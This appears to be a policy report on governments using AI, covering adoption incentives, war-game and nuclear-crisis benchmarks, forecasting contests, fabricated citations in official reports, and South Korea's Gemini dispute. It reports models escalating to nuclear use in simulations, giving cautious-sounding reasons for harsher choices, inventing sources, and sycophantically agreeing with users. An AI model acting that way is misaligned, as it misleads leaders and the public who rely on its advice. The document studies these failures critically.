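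Fear of blame used to hold governments back. *The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob, April 2025) listed among the causes of slow adoption that officials take a risk when they try something new and gain little if it works. Hegseth is trying to reverse those incentives. According to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he said that obstacles in areas such as testing, contracting and data sharing now count as "operational risks", and promised a wartime approach to the people and policies that block progress. Under his strategy, an office that refuses a data request from the War Department's AI staff has seven days to justify the refusal to an under secretary.

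Even a brave tester who doubts a model can see that approving it is safer for her than delaying it. If she delays it, everyone can see the delay and knows who caused it. If she approves it and it later fails, the failure may be hard to trace, and she can point out that she was following the strategy.

An adviser may also fear being blamed for not consulting a model. Saying that the AI agreed is a poor excuse for a bad decision, but admitting that nobody asked it may sound worse if everyone else does. This motive is plausible, but officials have little reason to admit to it, and none has done so publicly. The evidence that blame creates pressure is about people who slow adoption down.

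### The case for adopting faster

Vaintrob, writing for the research organisation Forethought, argues that the US government has good reasons to adopt AI faster than it was in early 2025, even though the systems carry serious risks.

She starts from the gap in AI use between government and the private sector. Private-sector job listings were four times as likely as government ones to be related to AI, and the Department of Defense accounted for 70–90% of federal AI contracts, which left civilian agencies further behind. She expects the gap to widen because governments have old computer systems, slow purchasing and trouble hiring technical staff, while companies that use AI well earn money and experience that help them use the next model. And if AI improves at an accelerating rate, an agency that stays two years behind will have a growing gap in capability.

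She warns first that such a government could not respond to a crisis caused by AI. Events might move too quickly for officials working by hand, and AI companies might take consequential actions that regulators neither understand nor supervise. Agencies can't fix this once the crisis has begun, because they need time to train people and update sensitive systems.

Her second concern is the balance of power. Companies and lobby groups that use advanced AI may gain money and influence. A government without experienced staff would find it harder to oversee its vendors or compare their products, so those vendors could steer it more easily. Power could also shift within government, towards agencies that had adopted AI and could therefore take on more work.

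Vaintrob's third argument is that an agency which refuses AI today is likely to adopt it later in a hurry, after a conspicuous failure or a change in political priorities. By then the models will be more capable and more dangerous to deploy badly, and the government may have fewer companies to bargain with. Gradual adoption gives officials time to test systems and learn where they fail, so on this view officials who distrust AI have a reason to start early.

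Some of her evidence is out of date. GenAI.mil has two million weekly users, so the military is hardly ignoring AI, although it was already ahead when she wrote. But the number of users overstates adoption. Another official whom Vincent interviewed said that GenAI.mil couldn't be used to build agents or work inside an email inbox. This official pays for Claude privately and estimates getting as much done in 20 minutes at home as in four hours on government systems. That is only one person's estimate, but it suggests a wide gap remains between what officials can do with AI at work and at home.

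The weaker step in the argument is the claim that using AI teaches a government to oversee it. A ministry that gives everyone a chatbot will learn a lot about writing prompts, but not necessarily how to inspect a model for hidden faults or when to refuse a contract. A regulator could learn those things by testing models closely, without depending on them for its daily work. Vaintrob's recommendations fit this reading fairly well. She wants agencies to hire technical experts, modernise their data and test systems before using them for high-stakes work. Her argument supports spending on these things much more strongly than it supports judging progress by the number of users.

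### Habit and private dependence

Vaintrob raises one of the main objections to her own proposal, that steady adoption could desensitise decision-makers to the risks or make them want more automation than the government can safely handle. She presents this as a possibility and does not measure it.

Suppose a model makes a serious error in one answer out of 1,000, and an official reads 500 answers over several months. The chance that none contains a serious error is 0.999 to the power of 500, or about 61%. In a ministry with 1,000 such officials, about 600 would have received no serious errors and could honestly report that the system works well, although the ministry would have received about 500 serious errors in total. Personal experience is a poor guide to rare failures, and people tend to defer more to a system with a good record.

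If this is right, gradual adoption gives an agency's technical staff time to find faults, but it also gives everyone else months of mostly uneventful use. These have opposite effects, and which is stronger probably depends on whether the technical staff collect errors from across the agency and tell everyone else about them.

Vaintrob also concedes that other countries may see American adoption as a threat and speed up their own. In the earlier game, a government that moves fast lowers its rival's estimate of *p*, the probability that the government is cautious. Each may then rush because the other did. This is a stronger objection to a military "race" than to giving a benefits office better software.

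Privacy International, whose criticism starts with ownership, compares public spending on AI to the subsidies that governments gave to oil, coal and tobacco, often at their citizens' expense. It worries that states are going from regulators to the industry's customers and business partners. It also complains that the public can't see how these systems store and process data about citizens and civil servants. Building a tool in-house may not solve the problem. For example, the British government's own tool for sorting responses to public consultations, Consult, runs on an OpenAI model.

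The comparison with oil is loose, and a government can regulate a company whose products it buys, as it does with medicines. But Privacy International has identified its real disagreement with Vaintrob. She expects that working with AI will make a government better at overseeing the companies, while Privacy International fears it will make the government less willing to oversee them. Both could happen, and a ministry might come to understand its vendor's faults very well just as it became unable to do without the vendor.

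In their September 2025 essay *AI in Government*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders try to separate AI from its owners. They warn the American left that rejecting AI because of the companies behind it risks "unilateral disarmament", the phrase Stanley used a year later about foreign rivals. They want elected leaders to use AI for public purposes, under rules backed by law and enforced by independent inspectors. One of the first commenters asked how they planned to separate AI from the people who own it.

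The Pentagon's answer is to use more suppliers. Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of its technology, told reporters in September 2026 that relying solely on one model had been a mistake, apart from the dispute with Anthropic. A second and third supplier would protect the department if one company withdrew its model or fell behind. They would do less to address Privacy International's complaint about the combined market power of the few companies that dominate the industry.

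## How good is AI advice on matters of state?

The best AI systems now predict clearly defined events about as accurately as the best human forecasters. Nobody has shown that AI models give good advice in a crisis. Researchers have recorded what models choose in simulated crises and how often they repeat the choice, but the simulations have no established right answers to judge those choices against. There is less evidence on how well models handle the legal questions and policy summaries that leaders' offices deal with, and some of it comes from government documents that were found to cite works that don't exist.

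### Why crisis advice is hard to test

In *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, Pozniak and Sania (2026) argue that ordinary benchmarks, the standard sets of questions researchers use to compare models, work badly in foreign policy because good answers are hard to tell from bad ones. People see only the results of the policy a government chose, other states hide their intentions, and officials in the same government may disagree about what would count as success.

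One paper screened 79,954 records of research published between 2018 and April 2026, mostly by title and abstract, and found 12 studies that evaluate AI on statecraft. Seven used games such as Diplomacy and Civilization, and the other five dealt with real-world matters. The count is somewhat too low, since it omits a 2025 foreign policy benchmark that the paper itself cites. Governments and vendors may also run classified tests. But a prime minister's adviser who wanted public evidence on whether to consult a model about sanctions or a ceasefire would find very little.

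### War games and nuclear crises

The first experiments were war games using language models that are now several generations old. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had models run invented nations. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and with no reliable pattern, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

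*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and a much richer game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced an action with a more aggressive one to simulate an accident, and only the side whose action was replaced knew it was an accident.

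In 95% of Payne's 21 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. No model chose any of the eight options that involved conceding something to the opponent, even when it was losing. The most conciliatory action any model took was to return to the starting position.

GPT-5.2 played far more aggressively under a deadline. It was restrained in games with no time limit and lost all four of those it played against the other two models. When there was a deadline, it used nuclear weapons every time and won six of eight games. A ministry that had tested the model only without deadlines would have concluded that it was cautious.

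These results are alarming, but they don't show that a model would advise a real president to use nuclear weapons. The models commanded a state in a game that somebody had to win, and in some scenarios they were told that they might not get another opportunity. The scenarios with deadlines also had different plots from the others, so the deadline may not explain all of the change. Two of the three all-out nuclear wars happened because the program turned an already extreme choice into a worse one. No people played the game, so nobody knows how often human players would have used nuclear weapons under the same rules.

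In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) put eight models in a role closer to an adviser's, asking them to recommend a course of action in 151 scenarios written by international relations experts. Half concerned escalation in a crisis, and the rest concerned arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied which country the model was advising and asked every version of every question five times, shuffling the options each time, which produced about 380,000 answers.

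In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers, but recommended threatening to use them in 8% to 22%, depending on the model.

Payne's 95% is a share of games, while the figure below 2% is a share of individual choices, which explains part of the gap between them. An average game in Payne's study had about 16 turns and therefore about 31 choices by the two sides together. If each choice had a 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, independently of the others, 47% of games would include at least one. The rest of the gap probably comes from differences in the models, the scenarios and the pressure to win. A low rate per answer is therefore less reassuring for a government if officials consult the model many times during a crisis.

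The models also often gave different answers when asked the same question again. A model's five answers all matched for only 43% of the escalation questions, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. For 24% of the questions, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something non-nuclear in others. An official who asks only once has no sign that another run might give a different answer.

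Consistent advice can still be bad, though. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often. Jensen and colleagues have no human answers for comparison, so their benchmark cannot show whether experts would have been more consistent or shown better judgment. The multiple-choice format also allows a narrower range of responses than real advice does. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, the models picked it for 14 of 24 arms control answers and each time proposed conditional cooperation, as a diplomat might well have done.

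### Does it matter which country is asking?

Models give different countries different advice in the same situation. On average, the eight models recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of this difference may be appropriate, since states have different nuclear doctrines. Pakistan, for example, which had the second-highest rate, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack.

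An earlier benchmark by some of the same researchers found a different pattern. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested seven older models on 400 scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. Those models often recommended less forceful action to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. The two results are compatible because the newer one concerns only nuclear threats and strikes, while the older one covers many other kinds of action. But a foreign ministry could not have used the 2025 results to predict how the 2026 models would treat its country. It would have to test the model it uses and retest it after each update.

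### How closely do models match human choices?

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with graduate students in the United States who had already played four crisis simulations, about the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and an American wildfire. Each group of students had represented one government or organisation and chosen one economic, one security and one political action per round. The researchers gave the models the same briefings and options.

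In the first round, the models chose the same action as the students between 25% and 54% of the time, with Gemini and Claude matching them most often. In the second round, agreement fell to between 16% and 33%, about the level expected by chance. Each decision offered three to six options, so a random choice would have matched the students between 17% and 33% of the time.

This suggests that a model's judgment may resemble human judgment at the start of a crisis but not once events unfold. It doesn't show that the models chose badly. The students were not experts, and each decision came from a single group, so a second group might also have disagreed with the first.

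The models' explanations all emphasized stability, cooperation and reducing risk, even though every model chose more severe actions in the second round than in the first. A leader who reads only the reasoning could therefore mistake a forceful recommendation for a cautious one.

| Study | Models tested | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Payne (2026) | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash | None |
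| Jensen and colleagues (2026) | Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-4.7, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3 | None |
| Jensen and colleagues (2025) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o, two versions of Llama 3.1, Mixtral, Qwen2 | None |
| Solopova and colleagues (2026) | Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3, Grok 4.1, Mistral 3, Qwen 3.5-Plus | Groups of graduate students |

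OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all released newer models since these experiments. They may behave better or worse in a crisis, and their higher scores on mathematics or coding aren't enough to show which.

### Forecasting

Forecasting is much easier to score because the outcomes eventually become known. A common measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% therefore scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Researchers average the scores over many questions, and lower is better. Somebody who always said 50% would score 0.25.

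The forecasting site Metaculus runs contests between people and bots, which are programs that use AI models to research questions and make forecasts. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question on Metaculus's own scale, a margin so small that two equally good teams would usually differ by at least as much through luck alone (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points.

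This result can't prove that the teams are equally good, because scores varied so much between questions that they could hide a real difference in either direction. Four of the ten professionals also beat every individual bot. But the trend is clear, and it appears in other contests too. In September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026). The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) he says that they are now close. He has an interest in the matter because he works with a company that makes AI forecasts, but he started out as a sceptic.

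ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record of prediction, is more disputed. In the last results before the newest 2026 systems, the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put the superforecasters ahead by 0.017 Brier points. In July 2026 the institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems had probably caught up.

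Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the institute compares models that keep improving with forecasts that people made in 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it too has an interest, but the objection is fair. The original superforecasters and the newer models answered none of the same questions, so the institute had to adjust the scores for difficulty. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Wilson's comparison avoids most of this problem because the people and the bots competed in the same season.

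The pseudonymous Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, raises a different doubt. Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and the forecasters receive the current market price. By August 2026, none of the benchmark's 527 entrants, including the superforecasters, had reliably beaten that price. So where a market exists, a leader's office could get a forecast about as good as an AI's by looking up the price. AI forecasts would add more on the many questions that have no market.

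Some older claims that AI had beaten superforecasters deserve less weight. *AI forecasting in 2026* points out that they rest on questions whose answers were already known when the models made their forecasts, so the models may have had information about the outcomes. The Metaculus contests avoid this problem by asking about future events.

Even the good results don't necessarily apply to a chatbot on a minister's phone. When Wilson combined all 274 bots in the contest instead of the best ten, the team lost to the professionals by 12 points. Forecasting questions also need precise wording and a date by which somebody can settle them. Leaders more often ask what would happen *if* they did something, as Trump reportedly asked Grok about capturing Maduro. Anybody could check that answer only because he went ahead, since nobody can score a forecast about an option that a leader rejects.

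### Why a high average can hide rare failures

Even a model that is rarely wrong is likely to make some errors when a leader's office uses it repeatedly. If a briefing depends on 20 separate facts and the model has a 98% chance of getting each one right, the chance that all 20 are correct is 0.98 to the power of 20, or about 67%, assuming the errors are independent.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured this problem on questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture or following a simple rule. The researchers wrote 136 sets of four closely related questions and gave them to 18 models, including the newest from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Under a stricter measure, a model passed a set only if it answered all four questions correctly four times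 each, or 16 correct answers out of 16. On this measure, the same five models averaged 86%.

If those models' errors had fallen at random across all the answers, the second figure would have been about 60%. It was much higher because the models tended to get particular questions wrong repeatedly. Asking the same question again therefore misses many errors. Changing the question slightly works better, because when one of the 12 best models got any of the four versions in a set wrong, it usually got only one wrong.

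Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong, which makes the test harder than ordinary work, and they gave the models no tools. The 86% is therefore not an estimate of how reliable a model would be in a ministry. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images, so the result is a stronger warning about maps, charts and photographs than about text. On the text-only sets, the nine best models passed between 83% and 97%.

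People make mistakes on easy questions too. The human testers got 80% of the 315 candidate questions right. The researchers kept 136 of these, partly because at least three of the four testers had solved each one. The testers got 91% of that set right, still below the best models' scores on one try. But people found logical deduction hard and counting objects easy, while the reverse was true for the models. An official's sense of which questions are too simple to get wrong is therefore a poor guide to which AI answers need checking.

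In 8% of the wrong answers, the model had answered a familiar version of the question instead of the one asked, for example by giving the textbook solution to a riddle with a changed condition. This should worry anybody who asks about law, because a model could similarly rely on the old version of a statute that parliament has just amended. The test did not include legal questions, so the result is only a reason to suspect such errors.

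### References that do not exist

Invented references are one of the easiest errors to prove, because anyone can look for the source. But they can be hard to notice, as Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha (2026) warn policymakers in *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models*.

The best-known case is a report that the consulting firm Deloitte wrote for Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations for about A$440,000. The report, which the department published in mid-2025, reviewed the system that automatically penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report credited a law professor he knew of with a book that did not exist. He then found more invented works and a made-up quotation from a court judgment. In October the department published a corrected version, which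 disclosed that Deloitte had used an OpenAI model, and Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department said the recommendations had not changed.

A second case came from closer to a head of government. In May 2025 the White House released a report on children's health by a commission that President Trump had set up. Reporters at the news site NOTUS found that seven of the studies it cited did not appear to exist. An epidemiologist listed as the author of one said she had not written it. The White House blamed formatting problems and issued a corrected version. It did not confirm that anybody had used AI, but other reporters found that some of the report's links contained a marker that ChatGPT adds to links to its sources.

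Two cases can't show how common the problem is, and a better search tool would probably have prevented some of these errors. What the cases do show is who caught them. In both, the government had published the document, and outsiders with time or specialist knowledge found the mistakes. A confidential note to a prime minister has no such readers. If staff don't open the sources, probably nobody will. (Experiments on how often people catch a machine's errors give mixed results.)

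### Which tasks does the evidence support?

The evidence for AI advice is strongest when a system with a public forecasting record predicts well-defined events. A leader's office could reasonably ask such a system how likely a ceasefire is to hold until March, and treat the answer much as it would a good human forecaster's. The office should keep the forecasts and score them, because it would soon learn more about its system from those scores than from any benchmark.

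The evidence also gives reasonable support for using AI on text work that staff can check against the source, such as finding a passage in a document, comparing two drafts or listing arguments against a plan. The best models make few errors on simple text tasks. Summaries are riskier than they seem because staff have to read the original to find what a summary leaves out, and none of these studies measured how often models omit something that a leader needed to know.

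Models remain largely untested on the kinds of legal questions that matter to a head of government. These experiments do not show how accurately a model answers a question about Korean law like the one in President Lee's Cabinet dispute, or whether it would answer differently in Korean. Because a government lawyer can check such an answer against the statute, a leader has good reason to consult one before publishing it.

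No good evidence supports letting a model choose between courses of action in a crisis. Models' recommendations vary from run to run, from country to country, and sometimes with the wording of the question. Nobody has shown that following them leads to better results. Models might still help by suggesting options that tired advisers have missed.

Pozniak and Sania propose testing models on small parts of the work, such as spotting signs of escalation or flagging ambiguous clauses in a draft agreement. They would compare people working alone, models working alone and the two together. A leader's office most needs this comparison because its realistic choice is between advisers who use a model and the same advisers without one.

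## Do leaders get the answers they want to hear?

Leaders can often get the answer they want from an AI model, even when the model isn't sycophantic. They may ask a question that has only one sensible answer, or keep asking until they get an answer that suits them. Sycophancy makes this easier. South Korea's Gemini dispute of October 2026 is a useful case because politicians on both sides published the answers they got.

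### The Gemini dispute

South Korea abolished its prosecution office on 2 October 2026 and replaced it with two bodies, the Serious Crimes Investigation Agency and the Prosecution Service. On 20 October the investigation agency's first head, Kim Ji-yong, attended a Cabinet meeting chaired by President Lee Jae Myung, as did the acting heads of the Prosecution Service and the police.

Earlier governments had avoided this. 观察者网's *事关国政，李在明：我问过AI了* (2026), citing the newspaper Chosun Ilbo, says that no prosecutor general had attended in the 25 years from 2000 and police chiefs had attended only three times. The opposition objected that Kim's agency might one day have to investigate the president, his party or his officials.

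On 21 October President Lee replied on X under the heading "I asked Gemini". 뉴스토마토's *AI에 물어봤다…중수청장 회의 배석 불가는 억지* (2026) reports the legal provisions listed in the answer he posted. Article 66(4) of the Constitution places executive power in a government headed by the president, and Article 11 of the Government Organization Act gives him supervision of the central agencies. According to the post, Article 12(4) of the same Act lets the heads of important agencies attend Cabinet meetings and speak if the prime minister designates them.

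The answer went well beyond listing laws. It called the objection sophistry and described the wish to keep investigators out as a dangerous idea that would put them beyond democratic control, according to the passages quoted in 뉴스1's *김지용 국무회의 배석 논란…李 "위헌적 억지" 반박에 野 "기가 막혀* (2026). Lee added in his own words that he would not direct individual investigations.

Opposition politicians began asking Gemini too. Yi reports that Kim Jae-won, of the People Power Party, asked whether attendance could undermine confidence in the neutrality of investigations, and Gemini answered that it could make their independence look compromised. 서울신문's *野 최고위 등장한 제미나이 “나는 통치 행위 대신 못 해* (2026) reports that Kim played a spoken answer from Gemini at a party meeting. His colleague Yoon Sang-hyun told a parliamentary audit that Gemini had described regular attendance as inappropriate. The party's leader, Jang Dong-hyeok,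 asked about President Lee's trials on corruption allegations, which the courts suspended when Lee took office, and said Gemini answered that of course they should resume.

On 22 October, Lee's senior secretary for public relations, Sung Ki-hong, responded that the president "only checked facts on laws" and had not asked an AI how to govern. Sung added that Lee had stated the same position at a Cabinet meeting on 13 October (성, 2026, *靑 "李대통령, AI에 국정 물은 것 아냐…헌법·법률 팩트 확인"*). Lee said he had cited Gemini to show how weak the criticism was, not because he lacked the answer.

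If these accounts are accurate, Lee had made up his mind at least eight days before he posted the exchange. He was using Gemini to win an argument, and it probably didn't change the policy. In the Korea Herald column *Stop saying these things about AI*, Lim (2026) writes that he knows of no earlier head of state who cited a chatbot to defend a government decision.

### Is it lawful, or is it wise?

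The answers look contradictory mainly because people had asked about different things.

| Who asked | Question | Gemini's answer, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| President Lee | Whether the agency heads may attend (a paraphrase) | Excluding them contradicts the Constitution and the Government Organization Act |
| Kim Jae-won | Could attendance undermine confidence in neutrality? | It could make investigations look less independent |
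| Chosun Ilbo | Is it right to have them attend? | It is uncommon under the Cabinet's rules, and in principle they are not among those who attend |
| Jang Dong-hyeok | What should happen to Lee's trials? | They should resume |

If the prime minister may designate agency heads to attend, Lee's answer was right that Kim Ji-yong could lawfully be there. Kim Jae-won's answer can also be right, because something lawful can still be unwise. People may doubt an investigator whom they have just seen taking notes while the president speaks. One civic group that usually sides with the governing party made the same distinction, saying that the president's power to supervise these agencies does not justify having their heads attend.

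The office's defence covers only part of what Lee posted. Anyone can look up whether Article 11 gives the president a power of supervision, but the charge that his critics are guilty of sophistry is not a legal fact. The answer also seems to present a permission as a requirement. If the prime minister chooses which agency heads attend, the prime minister can presumably leave some out. Governments did so for 25 years, and it would be surprising if they had all violated the constitution.

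The Chosun Ilbo's result is harder to reconcile with Lee's. Its reporters asked whether attendance was right, but the reply they quoted was about the rules. The two answers are consistent if "in principle" leaves room for the prime minister to make exceptions. If it doesn't, at least one of Gemini's answers was wrong about the law. A government lawyer could settle the question, which a third query could not do.

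Na Kyung-won, another People Power Party lawmaker, accused Lee of getting a biased answer with a biased question. Press reports quote the answer at length but not the prompt, so outsiders cannot check her accusation. The answer reads like a rebuttal, as would be expected if Lee had asked Gemini to assess or respond to his opponents' argument.

Lee apparently knew that Gemini had faults. He raised one in April with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, but accounts of what he said differ. According to 观察者网, the Chosun Ilbo reported him saying that Gemini sometimes fails to answer the question. Asia Business Daily quotes him as saying he had heard that it sometimes did things it wasn't instructed to do. In the reporter Lee's version, he said it sometimes produces unexpected answers. The fullest account doesn't support the claim that he complained about Gemini missing the question. Some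 of the difference may come from translating or paraphrasing spoken Korean. Hassabis replied that a model can go in a slightly different direction when its instructions are imprecise, which would have been useful advice in October.

### The same question, asked twice

Wording does not explain all of the disagreement. In *이재명, '중수청장 국무회의 참석' 비난에 제미나이 답변으로 반박*, written for the Korean edition of HuffPost, 김 (2026) asked Gemini how one should view the agency heads' attendance in light of the Constitution and the Government Organization Act. The first answer gave arguments for and against. When the reporter restarted Gemini and repeated the question, the second answer was that attendance was close to a "poison clause" that would destroy the investigators' political independence.

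A chatbot usually chooses each fragment of text partly at random from the likely candidates, and an early choice can affect everything after it. If the first sentence mentions two sides, the rest will probably describe both, whereas an opening about danger leads to a list of dangers. Two runs are too few to show how often Gemini gives each kind of answer, but they are enough to show that a single answer is not "Gemini's view".

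This makes it easy to get a particular answer even if the model doesn't flatter the user. Suppose 30% of a model's answers support the president's position, whoever asks. The chance of getting at least one supportive answer in five runs is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. Honest users can end up with that answer too. They may reasonably suspect that an unwelcome answer came from a badly phrased question and try again, and they tend to stop once they get a welcome one.

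To test separately for sycophancy, a researcher would keep the question fixed, change only the information the model has about the user's identity or opinions, and run each version many times. If supporters of the president got favourable answers much more often than his opponents, that would be sycophancy. None of the politicians in the dispute published a test like this, so the answers they posted can't show whether Gemini was sycophantic toward any of them.

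### How training produces sycophancy

Developers commonly improve a model by showing people two answers to the same prompt and asking which is better. They use these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. Then they adjust the first model so that its answers score highly.

If raters slightly prefer answers that agree with the user, the model can develop a strong habit of agreeing. The usual formula for the probability that raters prefer answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r_A and r_B are the answers' rewards. If two answers are equally good but raters choose the one that agrees with the user 55% of the time, its reward is higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2.

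Developers also use a penalty, whose strength is called β, to limit how far training can move the model from its starting point. At the theoretical optimum, training multiplies the odds of the agreeable answer by e^(0.2/β). If β is 0.1, this factor is e², or about 7.4, so a model that began by agreeing half the time would end up agreeing about 88% of the time. Real training never reaches this optimum, and developers can add data that rewards justified disagreement. But the example shows how raters can produce a sycophantic model without being especially vain.

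*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong, Korbak and colleagues, 2023) examined a dataset of human choices between AI answers and found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. People sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one, and reward models sometimes scored the sycophantic answer higher.

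OpenAI saw the effect in a product in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too flattering. The company said that adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the company released it even though some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off.

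Ratings may not be the only cause. In 2022, Perez and colleagues at Anthropic gave models short biographies of imaginary users and asked for the models' opinions. On questions about philosophy and AI research, the largest models chose the answer that suited the user more than 90% of the time, even before any training on human ratings. Presumably they had learned from ordinary text that people who talk to each other often agree.

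### How strong is the effect?

Researchers have measured sycophancy mostly on personal advice and factual questions, and much less on matters of government. AlgorithmWatch ran the test that comes closest to a leader's office. The model interpreted the evidence differently to suit each of two German politicians' offices, but the test used only one pair of emails.

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park, Viana and colleagues, 2025) tested how models responded with and without access to two weeks of real conversations from 38 people. A memory profile, the short summary of a user that some chatbots store, had the largest effect on how readily models agreed, increasing agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The effect varied between models and kinds of history. Models also reflected users' viewpoints more, but only when they could accurately infer them.

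Users seem to like sycophantic answers. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee, Khadpe and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, including when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In experiments with 1,604 participants, those who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right. They also rated its answers as better and trusted it more. Personal conflicts are very different from Cabinet disputes, but there is no obvious reason why a politician would be better at noticing sycophantic advice.

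When a model changes its answer because a user objects, it is sometimes correcting a mistake. In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) challenged three models' answers to mathematical and medical questions. The models changed their answers to fit the challenge in 58% of cases. About three-quarters of those changes replaced a wrong answer with a right one, and the rest, about 15% of all cases, replaced a right answer with a wrong one. A leader who objects to a model's answer and sees it change has therefore learned little about which answer was right.

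Loaded wording by itself can also bias a model's answers. In October 2025 OpenAI published a test of its models on about 500 political prompts, which ranged from neutral to emotionally charged. The models stayed close to neutral on mildly slanted prompts and showed moderate bias on charged ones. OpenAI was testing its own products, so it had an interest in a good result.

These experiments used models that developers have since replaced, and newer ones may flatter less. A government can't use the figures to judge how its current model behaves, but they are a reason to test that model with the leader's name and opinions in the prompt.

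### Are leaders more exposed than other users?

A model can reflect an ordinary user's views only after the user reveals them in a prompt or a long chat history. A president's speeches are already in the model's training data and in any news search, so the model can reflect his views once he is identified as the user. An account name, a stored profile or an aide's note that a draft is "for the president" could be enough to identify him. Jain and colleagues found that models mirrored viewpoints they could infer accurately, and a head of government's views are among the easiest to infer.

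Staff can bias an answer toward what a leader wants to hear before the model does. An aide who knows what the president thinks may write a prompt that assumes the president is right, and stop asking once the answer agrees.

Leaders also have trouble judging disagreement. Some of the people around them want them to fail, so they can't treat every objection as honest advice. Most won office after trusting their own judgment when others doubted them. When the facts are unclear, an AI that agrees with them may seem more objective than a minister who disagrees.

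Lee Ki-in, who leads the small opposition Reform Party, said that this had already happened to President Lee. *이기인 "'제미나이가 그러던데요?'⋯李 폰 좀 압수해라"* (김, 2026) quotes him asking how few frank aides the president must have if he answers worries about neutrality with a chatbot's reply, and whether only "the president and a chat window" are left. He was attacking an opponent and offered no evidence about what the president's aides had told him. Lim makes a similar point more carefully, writing that the president's framing of the post makes it seem that nobody had first consulted the ministries that interpret statutes or the country's constitutional scholars, though he doubts that the decision was really made that way.

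In one respect leaders are better protected than other users. Within a day of Lee's post, journalists and rival politicians had put their own questions to Gemini and published the replies. No ordinary user gets that much free checking. But it happened only because he posted the answer, and a leader who asks privately gets none of it. (Whether leaders have a duty to disclose such advice is a question of accountability.)

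### Human flatterers and artificial ones

Human advisers flatter leaders too, often because they want promotion or access, or because they are afraid. A fair comparison is therefore between a model and the advisers a leader actually has.

Flattery makes agreement less informative. Suppose a leader thinks a plan has a 50% chance of being good and asks an adviser who endorses 90% of good plans and 80% of bad ones. If the adviser endorses the plan, the leader should raise that estimate only to about 53% (0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8)). If the adviser objects, the leader should lower it to about 33% (0.1 / (0.1 + 0.2)). The same arithmetic applies to a sycophantic model, but the leader is less likely to know its endorsement rates than those of a longtime aide, because a vendor can change the model overnight.

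A human adviser can also show that an objection is serious by resigning, which means giving up a salary and a career. A model loses nothing by objecting or agreeing. Parliament can summon an adviser, ask what the president was told, and compare the answer with documents and other witnesses. When Yoon took Gemini's answer to the parliamentary audit, lawmakers could question him about it, but they could not usefully question Gemini, because any further replies would be new text and might change under pressure.

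On the other hand, a model may give franker answers than a frightened subordinate, because it has no job to lose and no rival to please. A leader can also ask it an embarrassing question without starting a rumour. In the Korean dispute, Gemini readily produced criticism of a sitting president's policy, and even the view that he should stand trial, which few officials in his own government would have told him. Much of this criticism went to his opponents, who would have welcomed it, so it is weak evidence of what Gemini would have written to Lee. HuffPost's reporter got a hostile answer to a neutral question, which is somewhat better evidence.

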